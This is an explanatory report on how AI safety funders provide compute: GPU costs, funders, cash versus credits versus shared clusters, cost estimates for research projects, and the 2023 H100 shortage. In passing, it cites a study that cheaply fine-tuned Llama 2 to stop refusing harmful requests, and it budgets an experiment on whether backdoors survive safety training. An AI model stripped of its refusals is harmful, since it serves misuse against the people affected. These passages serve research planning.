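# How independent AI safety funders supply compute: cash, cloud credits and shared clusters

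## What compute is, and who pays for it in AI safety research

Compute is the processing power a project uses. In artificial intelligence (AI), it mostly means time on specialized chips in data centers. AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems can go wrong, for example by pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and how to catch or prevent it. Much of this work consists of experiments on large models, and most researchers outside the big AI companies cannot afford enough chip time to run them. Foundations, smaller funds and public bodies fill part of the gap by giving money, arranging credits with cloud companies, or paying for machines that many teams share.

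Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives the usual case for this spending, which is that the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, and they have weaker commercial reasons to do basic safety science than to improve their products. This is a foundation's rationale for its own program, and the comparison of incentives is a judgment, but most of the funders below act on some version of this argument.

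Some safety researchers don't need GPUs. To study how a company's model answers, they can send it prompts over the internet through an API (application programming interface) and pay per query. Researchers who study what happens inside a model, or how its behavior changes with further training, usually need the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, on machines they control.

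### GPUs, memory and servers

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed it to draw images, but it suits AI because running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. According to the slides for Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing, GPUs do this well because the chip does many calculations for every number it fetches from memory, so it is seldom idle, and because programmers can use libraries of routines already tuned for the chip. Google's AI chip, the TPU, has the same basic parts. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes it as a core that specializes in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

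The H100, which the chip company NVIDIA launched in 2022, is the most common GPU in safety researchers' budgets. NVIDIA's rating of 1,979 trillion 16-bit calculations a second assumes the chip can skip many zeros; without that assumption, the rate is half. The H100 comes in two versions. The one for large servers reads its memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, while the plug-in card reads at 2 terabytes a second and has about a quarter less peak speed. A funder comparing quotes for "an H100" should ask which version each quote covers.

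For safety researchers, memory is often the tighter limit. A GPU works at full speed only on weights in its own fast memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of it. Each weight normally takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights fills 140 GB before the GPU stores any intermediate results. Holding it takes two H100s, which leaves 20 GB to spare. A program can instead keep the overflow in the host computer's ordinary memory, but it then runs far more slowly. Storing each weight in one byte halves the memory the weights need, but it changes the numbers that some experiments set out to study. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

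The standard server for large models has eight GPUs, and engineers often call it a node. In NVIDIA's H100 version, four switch chips connect every GPU to every other. The eight GPUs together have 640 GB of memory, enough for a model of 300 billion weights at two bytes each (600 GB) but not for one of 400 billion (800 GB). NVIDIA lists the server's maximum power draw as 10.2 kilowatts. An ordinary office socket supplies far less, which is one reason researchers who need such a server nearly always use one in a data center.

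When a model spans several GPUs, they have to exchange results constantly, and the connection between them (the interconnect) can become the slowest part of the job. The table below uses NVIDIA's figures for the H100. NVIDIA adds both directions together in its speeds for NVLink, its link between GPUs, and PCIe, the ordinary connection to the host computer, so the table halves those two. The last column divides 80 GB, one GPU's entire memory, by each speed to give the transfer time.

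| Path | Speed one way | Time to move 80 GB |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU's own memory | 3,350 GB/s | 0.02 s |
| NVLink, to another GPU in the same server | 450 GB/s | 0.18 s |
| PCIe, to the host computer | 64 GB/s | 1.25 s |
| InfiniBand network port, to another server | 50 GB/s | 1.6 s |

Data moves nine times more slowly between servers than within one, even over InfiniBand, a fast and expensive kind of network. Engineers design large training jobs around this difference. In the layout that *LLM training* sketches, each layer of the model is split across the GPUs inside one server, which requires constant communication. Sixteen servers divide the layers among themselves and pass results from one to the next. To use a thousand servers, many copies of the model train on different batches of data and combine their updates.

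A cluster with poor networking can run many separate jobs that each fit on one server, but it will run a single job across ten servers very badly. When NVIDIA introduced the board, it wrote that mainstream models fit within one server, but one of its examples was BERT-Large, a language model with roughly 340 million weights. The open models that people now want to study can be a thousand times that size. Whether a safety project needs fast links between servers therefore depends on the model it studies, and a funder can waste a lot of money on those links for people who never use more than eight GPUs.

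### The GPU-hour

Sellers price compute by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU reserved for one hour. The market-price indexes that SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes are in US dollars per GPU-hour, and they combine quotes from the largest cloud companies, from "neoclouds" (newer firms that mainly rent out GPUs), and from marketplaces and brokers. The sum for any job is:

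cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

A team that needs one eight-GPU H100 server for two weeks will use 2,688 GPU-hours (8 GPUs × 336 hours). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists such a server at $47.757 an hour if the customer pays in advance for a fixed block of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the firm has since updated. That is $5.97 per GPU-hour, or about $16,000 for the two weeks.

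Other sellers would charge very different amounts. IntuitionLabs finds H100s from $1.49 to $6.98 per GPU-hour. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, gives a range of about $2 to $12 for on-demand rental, where the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time, and cites one aggregator's median of $3.39. The same two weeks would cost about $5,400 at $2, $9,100 at the median and $33,000 at Narahari's highest price of $12.29. Narahari writes for Akash, a marketplace that advertises H100 rentals on the same page, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The spread is real, but much of it comes from differences in what the sellers offer. The lowest prices tend to buy a single GPU that the seller may take back at short notice, and the highest buy a full server from a large cloud provider.

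GPU-hours also hide a few things that matter later:

- They count reserved time. A GPU that sits idle all night costs the same as one that works.
- An hour on one chip is not an hour on another. At 16-bit arithmetic NVIDIA puts its eight-H100 board at about three times the peak speed of the equivalent board with A100s, the generation before.
- The total leaves out the shape of the job. One GPU for sixteen weeks is also 2,688 GPU-hours, but the 140 GB model from the earlier example does not fit on it.

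### The funders

Private foundations and wealthy individual donors supply most of the money. The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, in close partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Technical AI Safety Research* (2025), a call for proposals with a budget of about $40 million, offered to cover cloud compute among other expenses. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research. Its 2026 call offers grants of up to $5 million or more, and applicants can ask for either compute money or time on the foundation's own machines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian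 programmer and investor.

Regranting funds are smaller. They collect money from donors and pass it on in modest amounts, often to individuals or new projects. On Manifund, an online regranting platform, people with their own budgets make grants independently and can decide within days. The Long-Term Future Fund, the oldest of these funds, is closing after making more than 820 grants since 2017 totaling just under $35 million, an average of less than $43,000 each. EA Funds, which ran it, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that expects to make most of its grants below $150,000.

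Public bodies provide funding alongside private donors. The main example is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government organization that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute has closed applications and thinks a similar program in 2026 is unlikely.

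It is hard to say how much of this funding goes to compute, because published totals combine it with salaries and other expenses. Grant sizes give a sense of scale. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates how much each funder gave to AI safety in 2025, though it describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The last two columns below, calculated from those estimates, show the average grant and how long it would keep one eight-GPU H100 server running at the AWS price if the grantee spent it on nothing else.

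| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | One server for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1.8M | 4.2 years |
| SFF | $35M | 89 | $390,000 | 11 months |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | 11 months |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $26,000 | 3 weeks |

These averages hide a lot of variation, and hardly any grantee spends everything on GPUs. Still, the bottom row shows that a typical grant from a small fund would pay for a few weeks of one server, so a small fund that wants to support work on large models has good reason to look for alternatives to cash at list prices.

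Some independent funders also have ties to AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS belong to the UK project's funding coalition, along with Schmidt Sciences and several government agencies. The bulletin forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give about $250 million in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025.

### The routes from funder to researcher

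A funder can get compute to a researcher in four ways.

- Cash: the funder gives money, and the researcher rents GPUs or buys API queries from whichever seller suits the project.
- Vendor credits: a cloud or AI company provides a prepaid balance that the researcher can spend only on that company's services, usually before an expiry date.
- Government machines: a public body runs a large research computer, and researchers apply for time on it.
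- Shared clusters: the funder pays for a group of linked GPU servers, owned or rented, that many research teams use.

A shared cluster can be small. Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios* reproduces the text of an Open Philanthropy grant of $1,443,540 over three years, about $480,000 a year. The grant was for the organization Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a cluster for a single academic lab, with access for researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, runs a cluster that serves many more groups.

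The main tradeoff in choosing among these routes is that cash is flexible but exposes the researcher to changes in GPU prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring of 2026, reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40%. A team that had budgeted at the old price could then buy 29% fewer GPU-hours with the same grant. If prices fall instead, a grantee holding cash gets more compute than planned.

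Compute in kind removes some of that risk or costs the funder less, but it restricts the researcher. At $5.97 per GPU-hour, $100,000 of AWS credit buys about 16,750 H100-hours. At the median price of $3.39, the same number of hours costs about $57,000 in cash, provided the team can work with a cheaper seller's machines. The credit may still be an excellent deal for a funder who got it for nothing, but its face value overstates what the researcher received. A shared cluster protects its users from price rises as long as the operator owns the hardware or has fixed the rent, but they have to wait their turn, and the cluster may not have the right GPUs for their project. Schmidt Sciences offers access to its own machines "subject to availability and terms."

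A funder can combine these routes. The UK AI Security Institute decides case by case what mix of cash, cloud credits and expert researchers' time each grantee gets. When the UK government launched the project, it promised up to £5 million of AWS credits on top of the cash grants. Split evenly among 60 projects, that would be at most £83,000 each, so a team that needed more compute would have to pay for the rest from its cash grant.

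## Estimating how much compute a project needs

Before choosing between cash, credits and a cluster, a funder needs a rough idea of how many GPU-hours a project will use and how many GPUs it needs at once. The way to get there is to start from the experiments:

1. List every experiment, including the pilots.
2. Decide which experiments can query a company's model through an API and which need an open-weight model on GPUs.
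3. For the GPU work, find the smallest amount of memory that fits the job.
4. Time a short test and estimate the hours per run.
5. Multiply by the number of repeats, and add the runs that will fail.
6. Work out the peak (how many GPUs the team uses at one time) separately from the total.

### Working through the steps

The research question usually determines whether a project uses an API or open weights. In its 2025 guide to the research it wanted to fund, Open Philanthropy asked applicants studying backdoors (hidden behaviors activated by a trigger) or unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) to assume an adversary with full access to the weights, which rules out an API.

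The cost of API work is queries × tokens per query × price per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A team that puts 2,000 test prompts to five models ten times each makes 100,000 queries. At 1,000 tokens each and an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the queries cost $500, unless the API provider donates credits. If each test is a long task that uses 200,000 tokens, the same design costs $100,000.

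GPU estimates start with memory. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at two bytes each, so it runs on a 24 GB desktop card. Training it with the standard method takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, which requires two H100s. Training needs more memory because the program also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections.

The smallest setup that fits a model can use more compute than a larger one. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, estimated how long it would take to train Pythia, a family of open language models, from scratch on various GPUs. The version with 6.9 billion weights didn't fit on one H100. Training it would take 220 days on two H100s, 69 on four and 32 on eight. That is 440, 276 and 256 GPU-days, so a team using two GPUs would pay for 59% more compute than one using four.

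Khandelwal and colleagues estimate the hours a run needs by timing a small part of it. They find the largest batch of data that fits in memory, run one warm-up pass, time three passes and three updates of the weights, and multiply up to the full number of steps. When they instead calculated times from the chip's rated speed, the results were about six times too short. They also tested many combinations of memory-saving settings, and the median combination was 2.3 times slower than the best.

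Few cluster users seem to do anything like this. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) studied 7,399 jobs on a university cluster in fall 2024. Only about a fifth of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual time, and 34% of jobs hit their time limit, though users intended some of those timeouts. Chemists and chemical engineers used about 60% of the GPU time, so this is better evidence about academic users in general than about AI researchers.

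Repeated runs add to the compute a project needs. Training starts from random numbers, so researchers run the same experiment with several seeds (different random starting points) to check that a result isn't luck. The main experiment in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) took 2,160 training runs, because it covered 48 configurations of small models on nine tasks with five seeds each. Each run took only 7 to 12 minutes of GPU time, but together they used an estimated 260 to 415 GPU-hours, not counting the follow-up studies.

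### A fine-tuning study

Suppose a team wants to know whether a backdoor survives safety training. It fine-tunes an open model, or trains it further on new examples. The model has 7 billion weights, which is mid-sized for academic work but small next to the largest open models. The team compares 12 versions of the training with five random seeds each, for 60 runs. Each run makes three passes through 100,000 examples of 500 tokens, or 150 million tokens.

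In Khandelwal's timings, training a Pythia model takes 69 days on four H100s. Each Pythia model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so that works out at 45 million tokens per GPU-hour. At that speed, a fine-tuning run takes 3.3 GPU-hours. A team that hasn't tuned its settings should allow 2.3 times as long, or about 8 GPU-hours, which is two hours on four GPUs.

The other inputs are assumptions that an applicant should replace with their own. Testing each finished model takes 2 GPU-hours. Pilots and failed runs use as much compute as the final runs, and extra experiments for reviewers add a quarter. The team saves three copies of the model from each run for six months, at $25 per terabyte per month. GPU time costs $3.39 an hour, the median on-demand price that Narahari cites.

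| | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs (60) | 480 GPU-hours | 4,800 |
| Testing the 60 models | 120 | 1,200 |
| Pilots and failed runs | 600 | 6,000 |
| Extra experiments for reviewers | 150 | 1,500 |
| Total GPU-hours | 1,350 | 13,500 |
| GPU rental | $4,580 | $45,800 |
| Storage | $470 | $4,700 |
| Total cost | $5,050 | $50,500 |

An applicant who budgeted only for the 12 versions, once each, would ask for 96 GPU-hours (about $330), or 7% of the GPU time in the table. Some published costs are similar, though. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists a study in which researchers spent a few hundred dollars to get Meta's Llama 2 model to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful requests.

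Published papers are a poor guide to how much compute a whole project used. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the GPU counts in 140 papers with those the first authors gave when asked. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some respondents said they had left experiments out of the paper. Researchers also rarely publish how much compute their failed experiments used, so doubling the compute for the final runs is a guess. Logs from the applicant's last project would be a better basis for an estimate.

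The second column of the table is ten times the first because the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to the number of weights. The true figure is probably higher. Khandelwal's times on eight A100s rise from 9 days for the Pythia model with 1 billion weights to 77 days for the one with 6.9 billion, so 6.9 times the weights took 8.6 times as long. If that trend continued, a model ten times larger would take about 13 times the compute, or 17,400 GPU-hours.

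The larger model also needs different machines. Training it at 16 bytes per weight takes 1,120 GB of memory, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB. The team therefore needs two servers with a fast network between them, which the cheapest sellers often don't offer. At AWS's $5.97 per GPU-hour, the 13,500 GPU-hours cost about $81,000. The team could instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA, which should fit on four GPUs. But it would then be studying a different kind of training, and its results may not carry over to training all the weights.

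### An interpretability study

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. They often record its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer computes for each token, and then train small networks to break the activations into simpler patterns.

These recordings take a lot of storage. A typical model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 8 kilobytes per token per layer, so recording three layers over 500 million tokens of text takes 12.3 terabytes.

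Recording needs about 10 GPU-hours, even with untuned settings, because the model only has to read the text, which takes about a third as much compute as training. Suppose the team then trains 60 small networks (three layers, four sizes, five seeds) at an assumed 4 GPU-hours each. It then spends another 150 GPU-hours, also an assumption, editing activations while the model runs and checking whether the answers change. Prices and the allowances for failures and extra experiments are the same as before.

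| | 7 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | 10 GPU-hours | 100 |
| Training 60 small networks | 240 | 480 |
| Editing activations and testing | 150 | 1,500 |
| Pilots and failed runs | 400 | 2,080 |
| Extra experiments for reviewers | 100 | 520 |
| Total GPU-hours | 900 | 4,680 |
| GPU rental | $3,050 | $15,900 |
| Storage for six months | $1,840 | $3,700 |
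| Total cost | $4,890 | $19,600 |

This study would need only four times as much compute with a model ten times larger. The steps that run the full model would need ten times as much, but the recordings and the small networks would double in size, because a typical model with 70 billion weights produces about 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, twice as many as the smaller model.

Storage is more than a third of the cost for the smaller model, and an applicant who estimates only GPU-hours will miss it. If the team recorded all 32 layers, it would fill 131 terabytes and pay about $20,000 for storage over six months, more than six times its GPU bill. Fast disks attached to the GPU servers generally cost several times more than the bulk storage in the table. They may still be necessary, because each small network has to read 4.1 terabytes, which takes 68 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

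The cheapest fix is to delete the recordings early. Keeping them for one month costs about $310, and the team can record them again for $34 of GPU time if a reviewer asks for something new.

### The total and the peak

The median project in Hao's survey lasted 123 days. Over that time, the smaller fine-tuning study would use less than half a GPU on average, but each training run needs four GPUs at once. A team given one H100 for all 123 days would have twice the GPU-hours in the table but still couldn't train the model.

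The opposite mistake, asking for too many GPUs, costs more. A team that needs four H100s for 123 days uses 11,800 GPU-hours, about $40,000 at the median price. If it asks for 32 H100s for the same period, the cost is $320,000. Asking for 32 for only 15 days would provide about the same number of GPU-hours as the team needs, but researchers usually need to see one result before they design the next experiment, so many of the GPUs would sit idle. Large requests also wait longer on a shared cluster. On the one that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, the median wait was about two hours for a single GPU and two days for several.

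Some compute programs fix both a total and a deadline, which sets an average rate of use. According to the government page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, one route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours that a project must use within three months. Using the full amount would take between four and five GPUs running day and night. Such an award would cover about three-quarters of the larger fine-tuning study if the team could get 16 GPUs at a time and had its experiments ready when the three months began.

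### What academics already have

Applicants may already have some of the compute they need. The usual source on this is the survey in *$100K or 100 Days*, which *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still cites. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Only 10% had access to H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and recruiting through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels may have drawn more people who were frustrated about compute.

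The closest thing to a successor is the 2025 study by Hao and colleagues, who surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers on large general-purpose models. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs. The median across the accepted papers they analyzed was four, the same as in 2024. Papers on security topics, which are nearest to safety research, had a lower median, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey covers only finished papers, so it leaves out projects that researchers gave up for lack of GPUs.

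Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU counts from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among 2025 papers that gave a count, 36% used one or two GPUs, down from about half in 2020, and 12% used nine or more. Only about half of the 2025 papers reported both the type and number of GPUs, and the counts include industry papers, which tend to use more hardware.

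*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) uses institutions' own figures to give an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users in 2024, or about one for every three users. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on a government-commissioned UK survey in which almost half of users got their compute from local or private clusters. National facilities provided just under a third of academic usage, but that share may be too high because the way the survey invited responses probably overrepresented current users of those facilities.

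Compute isn't always what holds researchers back. *Resource Democratization* reports on a survey of more than 500 AI researchers by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Respondents worried more about talent and data than about compute. Academics reported using about as much hardware as industry researchers, though they said more often that their needs were growing faster than their access. A grantmaker can ask applicants what they would do with the same money if they couldn't spend it on GPUs.

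On these numbers, many academics could run either of the smaller studies on machines they already have, if they can wait in the queue. The larger fine-tuning study is much harder for them because it needs 16 linked GPUs, and 41% of the academics in the 2024 survey had no way to run one job across several servers.

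## The 2023 GPU shortage and what it did to research outside companies

These estimates assume that a team with enough money can rent the GPUs it needs, which often wasn't true in 2023. Start-ups with millions of dollars to spend waited months for H100s, and academic researchers usually had less to offer a seller. The shortage's effect on start-ups is well documented, but its effect on academic and nonprofit research, and on safety research in particular, is harder to determine, partly because those researchers were already short of GPUs.

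### How demand outran supply

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and did not expect it to become a mass-market product. The company soon needed far more GPUs to answer users' questions, while its competitors rushed to train their own models. Midha and Harris (2024), in *How GPU Access Helps Startups Be Agile*, estimate that this made capacity forecasts wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Midha leads a program at the venture capital firm a16z that supplies GPUs to start-ups, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but reporters at the time described much the same thing.

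Cloud companies couldn't catch up quickly because a data center takes six months to a year to build. In April 2023, Holmes and Gardizy reported in *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* that the largest clouds were limiting customers' access to AI servers. Some cloud companies had ordered extra chips too late, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage* in the newsletter The Batch, and NVIDIA typically took months to fill an order.

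NVIDIA couldn't quickly make more H100s because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, didn't have enough packaging capacity. Each H100 has a processor and several stacks of fast memory mounted side by side on one piece of silicon, using a TSMC process called CoWoS. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on a sudden tripling in demand for CoWoS, according to TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023). Shilov's *TSMC* (2023) reports that the company could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected the problem to last another year and a half.

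The memory was a second limit. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023), a widely read post based on conversations with cloud executives and engineers, describes it as very difficult to manufacture. SK Hynix supplied most or all of the H100's memory. Pascal also estimates that a new H100 took about six months to produce, though he wanted someone to confirm that figure.

Large buyers made the shortage worse by reserving capacity ahead, and some ordered GPUs they didn't need yet because they were afraid of not getting them later. Pascal adds up what the main AI and cloud companies might want and gets about 432,000 H100s. He warns that this is a guess and counts some GPUs twice, once for the cloud provider and once for its customer. The total also assumes Meta wanted 100,000; with his lower figure of 25,000, it falls to 357,000.

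Even during the shortage, NVIDIA sold almost 500,000 A100s and H100s in a single quarter of 2023, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3*. Omdia thought Meta and Microsoft had bought up to 150,000 H100s each. Small buyers went without because much larger ones were ahead of them in the queue.

### Waits, minimum contracts and deposits

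Reports from 2023 give a fairly consistent picture of the terms on offer:

- **Renting from a cloud company.** Some start-ups faced wait lists of nine months, and the longest lists ran to almost a year, according to Deccan Herald's *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, a reprinted New York Times story from August 2023.
- **Buying servers.** Omdia put the wait for H100 servers at 36 to 52 weeks. TrendForce (2024) gives a similar peak of 8 to 11 months.
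- **Ordering at scale.** Pascal is more optimistic about large orders. He thought a start-up that ordered 5,000 GPUs might get most of them in four to five months and the rest by month six.
- **Contract length.** Pascal describes three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for between a few hundred and a few thousand GPUs.
- **Deposits.** Providers wanted a couple of months' notice and a couple of months' rent in advance, according to SF Compute's *Bay Bridge*, a sales page from a company that two founders started because nobody would rent them GPUs on terms they could afford.

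SF Compute said other providers required at least a one-year contract for 1,024 linked H100s, at about $25 million, or $2.79 per GPU-hour. It offered the same number for one month at about $2.5 million, or roughly $3.34 per GPU-hour. The shorter contract cost 20% more per hour but required only a tenth of the money. SF Compute was competing with those providers, so it may have made their terms sound slightly worse than they were.

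The deposit of two months' rent on the $25 million contract is about $4.2 million. That is nearly three times Open Philanthropy's entire three-year grant for the Hofvarpnir cluster.

### Why money alone wasn't enough

Higher prices rationed some of the supply. Midha says short-term rates rose three- to fourfold between late 2020 and mid-2023. One start-up in a16z's portfolio had a signed contract but learned at the last minute that it would have to wait three more months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much.

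But sellers also chose buyers by how much they would commit to spend. A start-up had to sign for three years, committing six times as much money, to get the hourly price that a six-month contract had once secured. Cloud companies had good reasons to insist on long contracts, which help them borrow more cheaply, often bring in cash upfront, and protect them if prices fall. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in GPUs, got 96% of its 2024 revenue from committed contracts, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave's S-1*, which cites the company's stock market filing. These contracts typically run two to five years, and the customer pays whether or not it uses the machines.

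NVIDIA similarly gave each cloud company an allocation of H100s, and Pascal's sources thought it favored larger deals, more money upfront and well-known end customers. A cloud company could sometimes get extra GPUs by naming a customer NVIDIA liked. Inflection AI, a start-up that NVIDIA had invested in, announced that it had acquired 22,000 H100s. Pascal admits that parts of this are speculation. However, *The AI boom runs on chips, but their supply trails demand* (Seetharaman, 2023) also quotes someone who said that getting GPUs depended on "who you know."

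Researchers who rely on grants are at a disadvantage in a market like this. SFF's average grant in 2025, about $390,000, would have covered less than 2% of the one-year contract that SF Compute describes. A grantee with one year of funding can't promise to pay rent in year three, and a university is unlikely to take on that risk. Increasing the grant by 30% to cover higher prices would not have solved these problems.

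Even small requests for GPUs could go unmet. Eric Jonas left a teaching job at the University of Chicago in June 2023 to start a drug discovery company, and wanted 64 GPUs for six hours at a time. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way*, a Batch item from later that year, says CoreWeave's H100 prices started at $4.76 an hour. At that price, each session of 384 GPU-hours would have cost about $1,800. Jonas told the Times that there was "literally no capacity," and he was asking friends at equipment vendors and trading firms for spare GPUs.

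### What happened to academic and nonprofit research

Academics were short of GPUs well before ChatGPT. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 language-processing researchers, about a quarter of them in industry. In the previous year, a lack of compute had kept 57% from running experiments that were important to one of their projects. Among those who reported how many GPUs they had, 62% had fewer than eight.

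The April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues came after the worst of the shortage, but its questions and respondents differed from those of the earlier survey, so comparing the two can't show how much access to compute worsened in 2023. The later survey does suggest that cloud wait lists had little direct effect on most academics, since few had any money for cloud compute.

The shortage could still have affected the respondents through their universities. A university that ordered H100 servers in the summer of 2023 would have been a small customer facing a wait of up to a year. Few respondents had H100s by April 2024, which is consistent with long waits but also with the simpler explanation that universities couldn't afford them. Pascal gives a price of $300,000 to $380,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, while Khandelwal and colleagues put an equivalent A100 machine below $200,000.

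Academic-only teams were also becoming less common in compute-heavy research, especially on large general-purpose models, and more academics were building on pre-trained models from industry. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) documents both trends with a dataset of 650 models. The trends developed over years, so the shortage may have sped them up but can't have started them.

There is less first-hand testimony from 2023. Jonas said that getting GPUs for university projects had been frustrating even before he left. When the founders of SF Compute announced that they had found 512 H100s to rent out in small amounts, they received hundreds of messages, including some from graduate students and research organizations. Most of the delays and workarounds that reporters described were at companies. Docugami, a document-analysis start-up, tried to make its software need fewer GPUs.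 Hebbia, which makes AI office software, put a server with weaker GPUs in a closet and ran smaller projects on it.

For safety research, the main evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which at some point stopped taking new applications for its cluster of 256 A100s. CAIS explained on its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, that because capacity was limited, the program was primarily for professors, though others could apply. This is good evidence that safety researchers wanted more free compute than CAIS could provide, and that students and independent researchers were the most likely to miss out. But the form is undated and doesn't mention a shortage of GPUs for sale, and free compute would probably have been oversubscribed in any year.

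In *Center for AI Safety*, a customer story published by the storage company WEKA, Steven Basart of CAIS also said that safety work had recently become prohibitively expensive. His comment was about cost rather than availability. None of these accounts names a safety project that was canceled, delayed or redesigned because H100s weren't available. This plausibly happened, especially to people without a university cluster, but that is an inference.

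### Did safety researchers need H100s?

The shortage probably did little harm to safety research, because much of the field's work in 2023 ran on small models or through companies' APIs, and neither requires an H100.

The projects named so far mostly support this. The study that removed Llama 2's refusals cost a few hundred dollars. CAIS ran its cluster on A100s, and some users ran reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) simulations that each needed a single GPU. The worst documented delays there came from storage. WEKA reports that the file system began to slow users down when about 30 were on the cluster at once, and that the cluster had more than 200 simultaneous users after CAIS switched to WEKA's product. WEKA has an interest in crediting its own product for the growth, but more H100s wouldn't have fixed a slow file system.

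The shortage was also worst for hardware that few safety researchers used. Pascal found that waits were terrible for eight-GPU servers but good for four-GPU servers. In the 2024 survey, 70–80% of academics used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones, and the usual hardware was A100s or cheaper cards. There were also ways around the shortage: Google said its TPUs let it meet nearly all customer demand, and Docugami eventually got its GPUs through a US National Science Foundation program.

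Two things weaken the argument. First, A100s were hard to get too. One cloud executive told Pascal that everyone wished NVIDIA could make more of both chips. Demand for A100s was growing because the large open models released in 2023, such as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, needed two of them just to run. Second, researchers plan around the machines they have. Most respondents to the 2024 survey wanted to run more expensive experiments, so the small models in 2023 papers don't show that researchers only wanted to study small models.

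A lack of H100s probably stopped very little of the safety work that researchers were already doing. It more likely discouraged studies like the larger fine-tuning example, which needs 16 linked GPUs. A funder would have had to secure capacity for those studies in advance.

### Holding capacity before a shortage

If a funder waits for a shortage before ordering GPUs, they will probably arrive after most of the shortage has passed. At the lead times Omdia reported, servers ordered in August 2023 would have arrived between late spring and August 2024, but by February 2024 waits had fallen to three or four months. Voltage Park, a new cloud company that rented H100s on short terms, did not plan to admit nonprofits and research institutions until January 2024.

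Ordering early is risky, though, because even the companies closest to the market missed the surge in demand, and some then bought too much. Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them* describes companies that resold H100s in early 2024, partly because unused ones were expensive to keep. Firms with long H100 contracts also worried about NVIDIA's next generation, which Midha expected to be two and a half times as powerful. Rental prices fell from 2024 and rose again from late 2025, so a funder who locked in a rate could have saved or lost money depending on the month.

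Pooling reduces the risk, because one group can use the GPUs when another doesn't need them. Gajewski and Conrad (2023), the founders of SF Compute, proposed pooling for start-ups. Instead of using 128 A100s for a month, a member could use 512 for a week and leave them to others for the rest of the month. They hoped to charge $1.75 per H100-hour, about half what SF Compute later asked for a one-month rental. Venture firms did something similar for the companies they had invested in. Index Ventures, for example, arranged for Oracle to supply H100s and A100s free to its youngest companies. A foundation with dozens of grantees could have used its size in the same way.

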